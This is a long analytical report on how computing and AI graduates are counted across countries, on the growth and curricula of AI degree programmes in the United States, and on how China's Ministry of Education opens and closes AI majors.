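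Most Indian students also attend affiliated colleges, which teach the courses while a separate university sets the exams and awards the degree. A count that omits these colleges will miss most graduates. Polytechnics award engineering diplomas below degree level, which would inflate a bachelor's total if included. A usable Indian figure would combine the two computing headings, keep diplomas and postgraduate degrees separate, and count graduates rather than enrolled students.

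Even a careful count would be a poor measure of how many graduates can do technical work. Teaching quality differs greatly between an Indian Institute of Technology and a small private college, and a degree total counts their graduates equally. Quality varies in every country in the table, but the range is probably wider in systems that have expanded as quickly as India's.

### Why a high rate can mislead

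International students raise a country's rate even if they leave after graduating. If two-thirds of US master's graduates in ICT were nonresident, as they are in AI software-related fields, counting only residents would lower the US rate from 26 to about 9 per 100,000 people. The British, Irish and Australian rates would also fall, because universities there recruit heavily abroad for their master's programmes. But about 65 percent of Ireland's graduates would have to come from abroad for its resident-only rate to fall to 26, the US rate with international students included.

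According to the Czech Statistical Office, 1,443 of the country's 4,740 ICT graduates in 2025, or 30 percent, were foreign nationals. Excluding them would lower the Czech rate for all levels combined from about 43 to 30 graduates per 100,000 people. Whether to exclude them depends on what the rate is used for. Neither rate measures how many graduates join the Czech workforce, because some foreign graduates will stay to work and some Czech graduates will leave.

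The number of graduates per inhabitant depends partly on a country's age structure, because most graduates are in their twenties. Suppose that in each of two countries, three in every 1,000 people in their twenties earn a computing degree each year. If people in their twenties make up 16 percent of the first country's population and 11 percent of the second's, the first has 48 graduates per 100,000 inhabitants and the second has 33. A rate based on the whole population therefore favours Peru and Brazil, which have younger populations, over Germany and Italy.

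European statisticians often divide by the number of young people instead. Ireland's Central Statistics Office reports 40.1 STEM graduates per 1,000 people aged 20 to 29 in 2022, the highest rate in the EU, where the average was 23.0. That suggests Ireland's strong position is not just due to its young population, although this measure does not remove the effect of foreign students. The European Union's *Comparative report* gives a lower EU rate, 14.3 for 2023, mostly because it divides by people aged 20 to 34, a range of 15 years instead of ten.

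Degree length has little effect on the number of graduates per year. A three-year course and a four-year course that each admit 1,000 students a year and lose none will both produce 1,000 graduates a year. However, changes in intake affect graduate numbers sooner when courses are shorter. This is one reason British and Irish master's numbers, which come mostly from one-year programmes, can rise quickly.

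The structure of degrees matters more. France had 15,233 master's graduates in ICT in 2023 but only 11,516 bachelor's graduates, partly because its engineering schools award a five-year diploma at master's level and many of their students never take a bachelor's. France's low bachelor's rate is therefore misleading on its own. Adding bachelor's and master's graduates together would not solve this, because a German who earns both degrees would count twice.

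A reform can also move graduates from one level to another. France's short-cycle total fell from 10,820 to 5,835 in one year, probably because universities replaced a two-year technology diploma with a three-year degree for students entering from 2021. The first of these students finished in 2024, so France's bachelor's total should jump that year without a similar rise in the number of people studying computing.

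Online universities make it harder to link graduates to places. Stanford HAI reports that three largely online universities, University of Maryland Global Campus, Western Governors University and Southern New Hampshire University, awarded 6,112 AI software-related bachelor's degrees in 2024. These were 5 percent of the US total, so excluding them would hardly change the national rate. It would affect a ranking of US states far more, because the three universities' students live all over the country. Online teaching may have a larger effect in Brazil, where distance learning has grown quickly and could account for some of the 30 percent rise in ICT graduates.

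In small countries, a few graduates can change the ranking. Estonia's 1.90 doctorates per 100,000 inhabitants came from 26 graduates, and three more would have put it ahead of Finland. If each year's number varies at random around a stable average, a count of 26 will typically be off by about five, or 20 percent (√26 ≈ 5.1). For the United Kingdom's 1,060, the same calculation gives about 3 percent. Mexico's doctorates rose 76 percent in 2023, from 144 to 254. That increase is too large to be this kind of random variation, but it could come from a change in how universities report. Averaging over three to five years would make the ranking of doctorates much more reliable.

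### Women's share

Women are a minority of ICT graduates in nearly every country, especially at bachelor's level. In the OECD data for 2023, they earned on average 20 percent of short-cycle degrees, 22 percent of bachelor's degrees and 29 percent of both master's degrees and doctorates, according to Stanford HAI. Sweden had the highest bachelor's share, at 40 percent, and Chile the lowest, at 12 percent; Spain, the Netherlands and Switzerland were all at 15 percent. At master's level, Estonia led with 47 percent, followed by Greece with 45 and Sweden with 44, while Brazil, Poland, Slovakia and Switzerland were at 18 percent. The United States was slightly above average for bachelor's and master's degrees, at 24 and 35 percent, and slightly below it for doctorates, at 27 percent. The United Kingdom was below the United States at all three levels, with 18, 33 and 26 percent. Latvia's 86 percent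 of doctorates is the highest figure in the data, but it could mean as few as six women among seven graduates. Turkey's shares fell to about 30 percent a year after it had reported parity at every level, which looks more like a correction to the data than a real change. The newest European figures show little progress. Women made up 21 percent of EU ICT graduates in 2024, although they earned 58 percent of all degrees that year, according to Politis' *Women Outnumber Men Among Higher Education Graduates in Cyprus and the EU*.

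## AI degrees in the United States and Canada: how many there are and what they teach

The University of Georgia launched the earliest known master's degree in AI in 1987, according to Validated Insights. Carnegie Mellon University launched the first bachelor's degree in AI in 2018. Only five US universities had an AI major in 2021, according to *AI Degrees on the Rise*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI. By April 2026 there were more than 70.

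Some universities open AI degrees because nearby universities have done so. Boise State University started one in autumn 2025, and the University of Idaho and Idaho State University followed in autumn 2026. The Argonaut's *Bachelor of Science in artificial intelligence at UI approved by Faculty Senate* (2026) reports that Terence Soule, a former chair of computer science at the University of Idaho, named competition within the state as a driving factor. In Maryland, the flagship university announced two AI bachelor's degrees in the summer of 2026, Morgan State University turned a cloud computing major into an AI major, and the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, added a master's in AI.

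Some of these degrees were proposed before computer science enrolment began to fall, so they were not a response to the decline. Professors at UC Santa Barbara submitted their proposal for an AI major in autumn 2024, when national computer science enrolment was at its peak. The university's Academic Senate approved it in January 2026, according to Daily Nexus' *College of Engineering to offer new AI major* (2026), and the first students started that autumn. They will normally graduate in 2030.

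The number of graduates is still small. US institutions reported 151 awards under the official AI code in 2014 and 1,271 in 2023, according to Encoura's *Where the AI Program Market Goes From Here*. Data USA lists 1,653 for 2024, 30 percent more than in 2023. These totals cover every level from certificates to doctorates. Carnegie Mellon granted 234 of the 2024 awards, and nonresident students earned 812, almost half.

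### Why the counts disagree

News articles often report that the United States has 193 bachelor's and 310 master's programmes in AI, figures that come from MastersInAI.org, an online directory for prospective students. KDnuggets' *Mapping the AI Education Surge*, a promotional summary by the directory, shows that they cover "AI and AI-related" degrees at 304 institutions in 2025. These include 68 business degrees, such as MBAs with an AI focus, up from five in 2022. The directory has since grown to more than 900 degrees at 400 schools, according to ORISE's *MastersInAI.org*, but it is unclear how much of the growth comes from new degrees and how much from more complete listings.

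Times Higher Education's *Universities meeting fraction of demand for AI skills training* gives a second estimate, that about 1 percent of institutions offer an AI master's degree and 2.5 percent offer a bachelor's. With roughly 6,000 colleges and universities in the country, that would be about 60 institutions with a master's and 150 with a bachelor's. The bachelor's figure is fairly close to the first source's, but the master's figure is only about a fifth as large. "AI-related" can cover many kinds of master's programme.

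Muzny and colleagues at Northeastern University made the most careful count, which covers only programmes run by computing departments. Their software found each university's website through two search services, Google and Exa, and used DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, to pick out the computing department's pages. About a third of the links it found were wrong, so people checked them all and searched for the missing ones by hand. A second program used DeepSeek to identify each degree's type and extract its required courses. It labelled the type correctly for all 113 programmes in a test sample, and the team checked every label before publishing the map.

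The survey covers 569 institutions, which produced 86 percent of US computer science graduates in 2023. It found 361 undergraduate AI programmes at 249 of them: 73 majors, 89 minors, 118 concentrations and 90 certificates or other tracks. These categories add up to 370, so a few programmes probably appear in two of them.

DeepLearning.AI gives 78 majors and 103 minors for the same month, and Entrepreneur's *Colleges Want Students to Sign Up for Degree Programs* gives 74 and 89. Both took their numbers from the same Northeastern centre, which updates its map as it finds new programmes and receives corrections, so the figures are snapshots of one growing database. DeepLearning.AI also reports at least 1,000 AI programmes, which is almost certainly a misreading, because 614 of the 975 entries on the April map were ordinary computing programmes with no AI degree or track.

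| Source | Date | Scope | Bachelor's | Master's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDnuggets | 2025 | AI and AI-related degrees, any department | 193 | 310 |
| Times Higher Education | 2025 | Share of all institutions, converted to a number | about 150 | about 60 |
| Muzny and colleagues | April 2026 | Computing departments at 569 institutions | 73 | not counted |
| DeepLearning.AI | 2026 | Later version of the same map, 584 institutions | 78 | not counted |

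The Northeastern count of 78 AI bachelor's degrees is too low as a total because it leaves out other departments. The University at Buffalo has seven AI degrees in a separate Department of AI and Society. According to Times of San Diego, San Diego State University put its degree in artificial intelligence and human responsibility in its College of Arts and Letters. Adding Buffalo's seven degrees and the dozen majors that Entrepreneur reported as planned for 2026 brings the count to 97, so the total this autumn is probably around 100 or a little higher.

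The number of AI majors grew quickly in the first half of 2026. The Northeastern team counted 62 at the end of January and 73 in April, and its leader, Carla Brodley, told The Banner, a Maryland news site, that the number rose 36 percent between December and June. Part of that rise may come from older programmes that the software had missed.

### Research departments and Canada

The Computing Research Association asked departments about standalone AI degrees for the first time in its 2025 Taulbee Survey and published their answers in *Artificial Intelligence & Data Science Programs*.

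| Is there a standalone AI degree? | Bachelor's | Master's | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, in the department | 16 | 21 | 4 |
| Yes, in another unit, with the department taking part | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Yes, without the department | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| No, but planned | 25 | 19 | 5 |
| No | 77 | 79 | 119 |
| Other | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Departments and schools answering | 135 | 136 | 136 |

Only 12 percent of these departments run an AI bachelor's degree. If all 25 planned degrees open, the share will reach 30 percent. Interest in separate AI doctorates is much lower, perhaps because doctoral students already specialise through their thesis and gain little from a new degree title.

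Data science degrees spread through universities earlier than AI degrees, and their expansion looks nearly finished. Fifty of the departments run or share a data science bachelor's degree, and only two more are planning one. More than half of the 50 share the degree with another unit or leave that unit to run it. By contrast, computing departments run the AI degree alone in 16 of 18 cases.

The new degrees may also distort the trends in the Taulbee Survey. Among departments that answered a question about bachelor's degrees in AI, 22 include them in their Taulbee numbers and 36 do not. Many of the 36 probably have no AI degree. But if a department has one and leaves it out, students who choose AI over computer science are not counted, so the department appears to have lost them.

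None of these sources gives a separate total for Canada, and few of the departments in the Taulbee Survey are Canadian. Counting degree titles would also miss much of the country's AI teaching. In Ontario, for example, the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto, recognises master's programmes as AI-related whatever their name. For a 2024 master's thesis at Berkeley, which Muzny and colleagues cite, Niousha counted AI courses rather than degrees at 80 research universities in the two countries. Universities most commonly had three, and the number varied more in Canada than in the United States.

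### Where the programmes are

Texas had more AI degrees than any other state in the MastersInAI.org directory in 2025, with 39 at 21 universities. Florida, Pennsylvania, New York and California were the rest of the top five. These are also the country's five most populous states. Texas has 8 percent of the listed degrees and 9 percent of the population.

| Region | Share of AI degrees in 2025 | Approximate share of US population |
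|---|---|---|
| South | 38.4% | 39% |
| Midwest | 23.9% | 20% |
| Northeast | 22.7% | 17% |
| West | 15.1% | 24% |

The South's lead is therefore about what we would expect from its population. The West has surprisingly few AI degrees for its population, even though much of the AI industry is there. Its strong computer science departments may see less need for a separate AI degree. Stanford, for example, teaches AI as a track within computer science, in which students take seven courses from fields such as robotics and computer vision.

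AI majors are most common at institutions with either many or few computer science graduates. Muzny and colleagues found them at 18 percent of institutions with more than 100 computer science graduates a year and 14 percent of those with fewer than 25, but only 7 percent of those in between. Large departments have enough staff to teach a second major. Small colleges may be using the name to attract applicants, though the survey didn't cover motives. About a quarter of the institutions with an AI major are in the small group, so the number of programmes is a poor guide to how many graduates to expect.

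Sixty-three public four-year universities offered programmes under the AI code in 2024, more than any other type of institution, but private nonprofit universities awarded 62 percent of the degrees. Only 5 percent of historically Black colleges and universities offered an AI degree in 2025, according to KDnuggets. Morgan State, a historically Black university, has since started offering one.

### What an AI major requires

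Muzny and colleagues could analyse the requirements of 66 majors, and they converted each major's credits to the scale of a standard 120-credit degree. A typical US course is worth three or four credits.

| Credits in a 120-credit degree | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All major requirements | 65.5 | 36 | 106.7 |
| Required AI courses | 18.1 | 3 | 42 |
| AI electives | 9.9 | 0 | 27 |
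| Required computer science courses, excluding AI | 19.3 | 3 | 39 |

The average student takes about 28 credits of AI, or seven to nine courses, alongside five or six required courses in the rest of computer science. Mathematics and other supporting subjects fill most of the remainder. Few degrees match this average, because programmes vary widely. The whole major takes up between 30 and 89 percent of a student's credits, depending on the programme.

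The majors share some core requirements. A general AI course is compulsory in 92 percent of them, and the rest require machine learning instead. Seventy percent require both. The other requirements vary more. Deep learning, natural language processing and AI ethics are each compulsory in slightly more than a third of the majors, and no more than five majors share the same five required subjects.

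He, Pang and Lam did a similar comparison in 2024 of AI majors at eight leading Chinese and American universities. Muzny and colleagues report that AI courses made up 21 to 41 percent of the required courses in those majors.

Carnegie Mellon's AI degree requires seven courses in mathematics and statistics, five in computer science and programming, and only three under the heading of artificial intelligence, plus others in machine learning, ethics, human cognition and human-computer interaction. The University of Oklahoma Polytechnic Institute has a more practical degree with 15 AI and computing courses, including cloud computing. Drake University in Iowa offers a Bachelor of Arts in AI for humanities and business students that requires only two mathematics courses. A Drake graduate might be well prepared to manage an AI project but would need a lot more mathematics before starting a doctorate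 in machine learning.

Two AI degrees at the same university can differ almost as much. Syracuse University opened a technical bachelor's degree in its engineering college this autumn and another in its School of Information Studies. The second requires a minor in a field where students can apply AI (Dwyer, 2026, *5 Things to Know about the University's Newest AI Degrees*).

An AI minor requires much less coursework, averaging 19 credits, about six of them from required AI courses. Of the 87 minors in the survey, 59 require just one specific course, 24 require two or three, and four let students choose everything from a list. None of the 87 requires both a general AI course and a machine learning course.

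### AI and computer science at UC San Diego

UC San Diego runs its AI and computer science majors in one department and publishes sample four-year plans for each, so they can be compared directly. The counts below come from the autumn 2026 plans in *B.S. Artificial Intelligence (CSE-BS-004)* and *B.S. Computer Science (CSE-BS-002)*, and include every course slot except general university requirements. Students who start with the beginners' programming course need one course fewer in either major, because that course also fills an elective slot.

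| Courses in the sample plan | AI | Computer science |
|---|---|---|
| Same in both: programming, algorithms, mathematics, statistics, science, one lower-level elective | 16 | 16 |
| New lower-level courses for AI majors | 2 | 0 |
| Software engineering | 0 | 1 |
| Second lower-level elective | 0 | 1 |
| Required upper-level AI and machine learning | 3 | 0 |
| AI electives | 3 | 0 |
| Ethics | 1 | 0 |
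| Systems, theory and applications electives | 6 | 9 |
| Open electives | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 32 | 33 |

Sixteen of the 18 courses in the first two years are the same. Both groups study data structures, discrete mathematics, computer organisation, linear algebra and algorithm design. Nine of the AI major's 32 courses (28 percent) are specific to it, which is within the range that He, Pang and Lam found.

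Compared with computer science students, AI students mainly give up electives. They have one open elective instead of six, and one fewer elective in each of systems, theory and applications. The only required course they lose is software engineering, which they can still take as an elective. Computer science students can graduate without taking any AI, or they can use their six open electives to take all three upper-level AI courses that the AI degree requires and three more from the AI list. Students who take those six courses would miss the new introductory courses but otherwise learn much the same AI.

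The first of the new courses, CSE 25, teaches AI in the first year, while most of the department's machine learning courses come in the last two years. Over ten weeks, students work with perceptrons, neural networks, language models and reinforcement learning, and build a small AI agent in a group. They write it up as a conference paper to learn how researchers present their work, according to UC San Diego's *Students Get an Intro to AI in First AI Major Class*.

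Students who entered the degree in 2025 could choose between deep learning and two more traditional AI courses. For students entering in 2026, the department made deep learning compulsory and removed one open elective to make room for it.

### The argument over separate degrees

Supporters of AI majors can point out that AI is often optional in a computer science degree. Curriculum guidelines co-written in 2023 by the Association for Computing Machinery, the field's main professional society, recommend spending just 12 of 270 core hours on it. A separate major ensures that every student learns AI in a sensible order, starting in the first year.

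A concentration can provide most of this without a new degree. According to the University of Massachusetts Amherst, students in the AI concentration it started this autumn take the same foundation courses as every other computer science major and then follow a set path through AI. A separate major adds a different title, its own admissions and perhaps an earlier start. Those may help a university recruit students, but they aren't strong educational reasons for creating one.

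Universities also cite demand from employers. Syracuse University justifies its AI degrees partly with figures showing that US job postings requiring AI skills grew 144 percent in the year to April 2026, against 7 percent for all postings. But jobs that require AI skills don't necessarily require an AI degree. More than half of the postings that listed such skills in 2024 were for roles outside technology, according to data quoted by Validated Insights, and employers filling those roles will presumably still look for people trained in the relevant field, such as accounting.

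Lisa Meeden, a computer science professor at Swarthmore College who has studied robot learning for 30 years, thinks students should major in computer science and take AI courses within it. She told The Banner that AI is too narrow to be its own major, and that learning to use the newest tool doesn't teach students what it is built on. A graduate with weak foundations would also find it harder to adapt when the tools change. A second-year computer science student at UC Santa Barbara told the Daily Nexus that an AI major might limit job options.

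Designers of the new majors reply that they have kept the foundations of computer science. Temple University built its AI major on the computer science one, partly so that students can move easily between the two, according to *Stephen MacNeil Helped Create Temple's New AI Major* (2026), a post on the website of one of the major's designers. Under UC San Diego's plan, AI students take nearly all the same basic courses as computer science students and may switch to computer science without restriction.

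Meeden's objection is still right about some programmes. A major with three credits of computer science outside AI has room for only one such course, which isn't enough to make anyone a solid programmer. Applicants would do better to check that a programme teaches algorithms, systems, linear algebra and probability than to rely on the degree's name. Career outcomes can't settle the argument yet, because most of these majors have few or no graduates. Carnegie Mellon's is older, but its students were among the strongest applicants in the country and would probably have done well with a computer science degree too.

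### New students or relabelled ones

An AI major adds to the supply of computing graduates only if it attracts people who would otherwise have studied a subject outside computing. For those who would have chosen computer science, it changes only the name of their degree and perhaps a quarter of their courses.

About 150 first-year students joined UC San Diego's AI major in autumn 2025, even though the department limited the size of the class, according to *AI Majors Surge Nationwide, Reshaping the Future of Tech Education* (Shein, 2025). None of them had moved from computer science, because the department barred its existing students from switching into the major.

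Applicants to the AI major could still have applied to computer science if the AI major had not existed. The department's chair, Steven Swanson, told the San Francisco Chronicle that AI had attracted 20 percent of the department's undergraduate applications over two years, Government Technology reports. That percentage doesn't show whether the major increased the total number of applications. If the department now receives 10,000 applications, for example, 2,000 of them would be for AI. All 2,000 may be extra if the department received 8,000 before, but if it already received 10,000, the AI major has probably just divided the same pool.

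Other details suggest a good deal of relabelling. About a quarter of the students in the first CSE 25 class had already taken an AI course in high school or over a summer, so they were likely candidates for a computing degree anyway. The engineering dean announced the programme as a "new computer science major" (Pisano, 2025, *New Artificial Intelligence Major*). Even if all 150 students were new, they would replace less than a fifth of the roughly 800 computer science majors the University of California lost across its campuses that year.

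UC Santa Barbara at first offered its AI major only to selected students it had already admitted to computer science, so the first class brought in no additional students. Morgan State's conversion of its cloud computing major created no additional places, though it could attract new applicants later.

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has one of the most popular programmes, a major in AI and decision-making. It had 37 students in 2022–23, according to The College Fix, and almost 330 in autumn 2025, when only computer science was larger. MIT students choose a major after they arrive, and the university doesn't admit more people because one major is popular, so the growth must have come almost entirely from students who would have been at MIT anyway. They may have left computer science, or they may have left physics or economics, in which case the major brought more people into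 computing. Enrolment in MIT's other majors over the same years would help to show which.

The University of South Florida reported that its new college of AI and cybersecurity had more than 3,000 students in its first semester. This figure is the least useful for judging new demand, because the college took over existing computing programmes and their students.

There is better evidence of students from outside computer science at the University at Buffalo. Its seven newer degrees combine AI with subjects such as economics, linguistics, geography and philosophy. They had 30 students in January 2026, and the university had admitted nearly 200 more for the autumn, according to the University at Buffalo (2026). Many admitted students go elsewhere, and if one in four enrolled, there would be about 50 new students. MeriTalk reports that the university expects more than 300 students across the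 seven degrees by the fifth year, or about 43 per degree. Many would probably have studied only the partner subject otherwise, so they are new to AI. But the degrees concentrate on using AI in that subject and on AI's effects on society, so few of these students are likely to become researchers who develop new AI methods.

Buffalo's AI master's programme is more technical and grew from five students in 2020 to 103 in 2024. Computing master's degrees also boomed across the country in those years, so the programme may have drawn students away from Buffalo's other engineering degrees or from other universities.

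The students most clearly new to the field are those taking AI minors. Fortune's *The computer science major is dying* (2026) reports that psychology, music and biology majors are signing up for these minors even as computer science enrolment falls. But a minor alone is little preparation for technical work.

National figures are consistent with a shift from computer science to AI, but they don't prove one. Built In's *The Computer Science Degree is Losing Its Luster* cites a Computing Research Association survey of 130 universities, in which 62 percent reported falling computer science enrolment in 2025–26 and 56 percent reported rising AI enrolment. These are shares of universities, so one that gained ten AI students counts as much as one that gained 300. There are also too few AI students to make up for the losses. Times Higher Education reports only about 7,000 people on AI programmes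 that carry academic credit, at all levels, while four-year universities lost about 26,000 computer science majors in 2025 alone.

UC Santa Barbara may soon provide a better test of whether AI degrees attract new applicants or draw them from computer science. Its admissions director, Cuka Acosta, told school counsellors in 2025 that the university was having trouble filling computer science because applicants wanted AI programmes. The AI major opens to all applicants for 2027–28. The new degree is probably attracting new people if applications to AI and computer science combined then rise well above their earlier level while campuses without an AI major see no such rise, and probably isn't if computer science applications fall by as many as AI applications rise.

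## China's AI majors: how the state opens and closes degree programmes

Chinese universities can admit undergraduates only to majors that the Ministry of Education has recorded or approved, usually under a name from a national catalogue. This makes AI majors easier to count in China than in the US, where universities can invent degree titles and have some freedom in how they code degrees for the government. The ministry approved the first 35 AI majors in 2018, and more than 600 universities had one by 2026. By comparison, Muzny and colleagues found 73 AI majors in US computing departments in April 2026, though US universities also teach a lot of AI under other names.

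### From the catalogue to the first graduates

The Ministry of Education's *普通高等学校本科专业目录（2025年）* (2025), the national catalogue, lists every major with a code. The code for AI is 080717T. The first two digits stand for engineering, the first four for electronic information, and the T marks a major created to meet a special economic or social need. The AI code doesn't have the K that some codes carry to show that the state controls which universities may offer the major.

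An AI major is much easier to open because it is not a K major. Under the ministry's 2012 regulation on undergraduate majors, a national expert committee reviews each application for a K major or for one that is not yet in the catalogue. For any other major, a university only has to file its plans. The provincial education department checks that the paperwork is in order, and the ministry publishes the result. AI was a new major in 2018, so the first 35 universities needed approval, but later ones only had to file.

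Universities must still have a related discipline to build on, steady demand for graduates, a teaching plan, enough full-time teachers, and money and space. A 2024 ministry notice added a preliminary application, which universities should normally submit a year before the full one. The table shows the ordinary timetable for a university that starts the process now.

| Step | Likely date |
|---|---|
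| Preliminary application | 2026 |
| Full application, followed by a month of public comment | Summer 2027 |
| Province sends the application to the ministry | September 2027 |
| Ministry publishes the results | Spring 2028 |
| National entrance examination | June 2028 |
| First students start | September 2028 |
| Province evaluates the major in the first class's final year | 2031–32 |
| First graduates | Summer 2032 |

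The regulation requires the ministry to publish results by the end of November, but in practice they appear the following spring. The ministry's notice for the 2024 round is dated April 1, 2025.

A university may not advertise a major or admit students to it before then. Afterwards, it publishes an enrolment plan that divides its places among majors and among applicants' home provinces, within limits set by the education authorities. Applicants take the national entrance examination, the gaokao, and rank the universities and majors they want. Greater demand for a major can therefore raise the scores needed for entry without increasing the number of students admitted.

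When the first class in a new major reaches its final year, the province evaluates the major and decides whether it may keep admitting students. The university also needs the right to award a degree in the subject. The ministry approved an AI major at Jinan University in Guangzhou in 2020, and the university applied to the province for that right in March 2024.

Zhang Duanhong, an education policy researcher at Tongji University, estimates that a new major takes four to five years from planning to its first graduates, according to Xinhua's *As AI reshapes jobs, China's universities race to patch up traditional majors* (2026). The preliminary application now makes it closer to six years on the ordinary route.

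The ministry can shorten the process through a "green channel" for urgent national priorities, according to its official question-and-answer text, which Hangzhou Normal University reprinted in 2025. After the normal deadline in 2024, the ministry guided six universities through opening a major in low-altitude technology, which covers drones and small aircraft. The universities planned to admit 360 students in 2025. Provinces can also waive the preliminary application for majors they need urgently, and about a third of the applications in the 2024 round had skipped it.

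### What the count of 626 includes

The most quoted total is over 626 institutions offering "AI-related degrees", reported in *Universities rush to offer AI majors* (Zou, 2025), an article in the state newspaper China Daily. This most likely counts only the AI major, though the phrase could also cover robotics, data science and several other majors.

The best evidence is the starting point of the series, which is 35. Prest, an analyst at the British Council, listed the new majors from the 2018 round separately: 35 in artificial intelligence, 96 in intelligence science and technology, 101 in robotics engineering and 203 in data science. The series must therefore leave out the other three. Zou (2026), in *Universities cater to AI study demand*, used ministry data to report that more than 600 universities had "AI undergraduate programs", a count that also starts from 35.

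The ministry's records fit this reading. A table in the Hangzhou bulletin shows that universities added the AI major 322 times between the start of the 2021–2025 national plan and April 2025, more than any other major. The first 35 bring the total to 357. The other 269 would have to come from rounds the table leaves out, chiefly those just after 2018, when the major was new and many universities wanted it.

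The 322 additions may come from fewer than 322 universities. The ministry's *2021年度普通高等学校本科专业备案和审批结果* (2022), which gives the results for the 2021 round, lists a four-year AI major at Peking University and a two-year second degree in AI at Beijing University of Chemical Technology for people who already have a bachelor's. A university that offers both could appear twice. The current number of universities is probably somewhat above 626, because another round of results came out in April 2026.

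### How many students there are

Approvals show how many universities may teach the major but not how many students they admit. A university might open a class of 30 or 200, and might fill it with students it would otherwise have put in computer science.

A few published class sizes allow a rough estimate of the national intake. Harbin Engineering University admits 30 students a year to each of its two double degrees with AI, and one school at Beijing Jiaotong University admits a total of 320 to its four AI-related majors, or 80 each. If 600 universities each admitted between 30 and 80 students, the national intake would be between 18,000 and 48,000 a year. None of these examples is an ordinary AI major, so the true figure could well be outside that range.

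The number of graduates is smaller because the first students started in 2019 and finished in 2023, and any four-year major that the ministry listed in 2023 or later has no graduates yet. Even if no university opened another AI major, the number of graduates would keep rising until about 2030.

### Opening 10,200 programmes and cutting 12,200

The AI major is part of a much larger reorganisation. Between 2021 and 2025, Chinese universities added 10,200 undergraduate programmes (each being one major at one university) and withdrew or suspended 12,200, as Lin (2026) reports in *China Adds 38 New College Majors, Including Embodied AI and Low-Altitude Economy*. These changes equal 36 percent of the roughly 62,800 programmes China had in April 2025, in line with the ministry's figure of more than 30 percent. In 2023, the government planned to change about 20 percent by 2025, according to Caixin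 Global.

These numbers make the change look larger than it was. A university that renames a major has to file the new name as an addition and the old one as a withdrawal, so a single renaming counts as both. Universities also suspended more programmes than they withdrew in the 2024 round (2,220 compared with 1,428), and a suspended programme can start admitting students again. It normally has to close only after five years without new students.

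*China's universities cut 12,000 obsolete degrees* (Yang, 2026) reports that the cuts were concentrated in the arts, humanities, foreign languages and management. The Hangzhou bulletin, which lists withdrawals up to April 2025 but not suspensions, shows that older computing majors also lost many programmes.

| Major | Times added | Times withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 322 | 0 |
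| Intelligent manufacturing engineering | 209 | 0 |
| Data science and big data technology | 149 | 1 |
| Software engineering | 48 | 8 |
| Computer science and technology | 42 | 14 |
| Internet of things engineering | 34 | 20 |
| Network engineering | 10 | 45 |
| Information and computing science | 13 | 96 |
| Information management and information systems | 10 | 122 |

Information management and information systems, which the catalogue classes as management, was the most frequently withdrawn major in the country. The last three majors in the table together lost 263 programmes and gained 33. Some universities have probably replaced one of these majors with AI and kept many of the same teachers, so some of the growth in AI degrees is likely to be relabelling, as in the United States. The national totals cannot show which universities did this.

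No university had withdrawn an AI major by April 2025. This is weak evidence that the programmes are good, because the first class had graduated less than two years earlier and universities would normally suspend a struggling programme before withdrawing it. Some universities were still opening internet of things engineering, a fashionable major of the 2010s, while others were closing it, and the same may later happen with AI.

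The 2026 catalogue has 883 majors. The 38 new ones include AI for business, brain-computer science and embodied intelligence, which concerns AI that controls a robot or other physical machine. Xi'an Jiaotong University noted in November 2025 that seven universities had applied to open the embodied intelligence major. The ministry had approved nine by April 2026, and according to NetEase News, universities with newly approved majors could recruit through that summer's entrance examination.

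Provinces also steer which majors universities offer. Zhejiang gives more money per student to majors that match its manufacturing industries. Henan's education department (2024) has experts compare proposed majors with the province's industrial plans before it decides which to support. The ministry has also had provinces publish lists of majors in short supply and majors at risk of oversupply. The lists cover 473 majors, according to a bulletin from China University of Mining and Technology.

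### Extra places at leading universities

In 2026 several universities in the Double First-Class group, which the state funds to reach world standing, raised their undergraduate intake. This lets them train more people, whereas opening a major may only move students from one subject to another. China Daily's *China's top universities expand enrollment in AI, strategic fields* (2026) lists 600 extra places at Southeast University, 400 at Xidian, 360 at Xi'an Jiaotong, 300 each at Fudan, Nanjing and Lanzhou, and 180 at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications.

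That makes 2,440 extra places at seven universities, but besides AI they also cover microchips, new materials, energy and other fields. China Agricultural University is adding 320, some of them in veterinary medicine and sociology. Some increases are also small. The University of Science and Technology Beijing is adding 90 places, which raises its total intake by 2.5 percent to 3,690.

Double First-Class universities plan to add more than 100,000 undergraduate places across all subjects over five years, according to TechNews 科技新報's *中國大學擴招集中 AI 領域，專家示警水準參差難就業* (2026). If even a tenth of those places went to AI, that tenth could matter more for research than many of the new majors at smaller colleges, because these universities have the laboratories and doctoral programmes future researchers need.

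### Peking University and Taizhou University

Peking University and Taizhou University used the same form to apply to open the AI major. Peking University applied in March 2021 and named Zhu Songchun, a well-known computer vision researcher, as head of the programme. Taizhou University (2024) applied in August 2024. It is a public university in Jiangsu province that grew out of a teacher-training school and has taught bachelor's students only since 2013.

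| Whole university, at the time of application | Peking University | Taizhou University |
|---|---|---|
| Existing undergraduate majors | 132 | 35 |
| Undergraduates admitted the previous year | 3,660 | 3,948 |
| Full-time teachers | 3,112 | 594 |
| Associate professors or above | 89% | 45% |
| New undergraduates per teacher | 1.2 | 6.6 |

The difference in teaching is smaller than the last row suggests, because Peking's staff also supervise many graduate students and run large research programmes. But students who want to become researchers benefit from being close to that research, and Taizhou has much less of it.

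A curriculum book from Xi'an Jiaotong University says the university selects AI students from gaokao applicants, a programme for gifted younger students and newly arrived undergraduates. They must be strong in mathematics and physics, and their training includes supervised research and visits abroad. Beihang University's *Major Introduction of School of Artificial Intelligence (Institute of Artificial Intelligence)* describes AI degrees centred on mathematics, with an emphasis on aerospace.

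Provincial universities more often train engineers for local employers. Zhejiang Wanli University builds its major around devices with AI chips for smart manufacturing. *人工智能专业2025版本科人才培养方案* (Dong, 2025) sets out a programme for applied engineers at Guilin University of Technology in Guangxi, a less wealthy southern region. The programme also takes graduates of shorter vocational courses for two years. In the far west, China University of Petroleum's Karamay campus combines AI with oil, gas and geology, and shares a training base with the technology company Huawei and a local cloud-computing park (*人工智能专业2025级本科培养方案*, 2026).

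Inland universities also have strong programmes. Xidian and Xi'an Jiaotong, in Shaanxi, and Lanzhou, in Gansu, together account for 1,060 of the 2,440 extra places. Taizhou, by contrast, is in one of the richest coastal provinces. A university's rank probably affects an AI student's education more than whether it is inland or on the coast.

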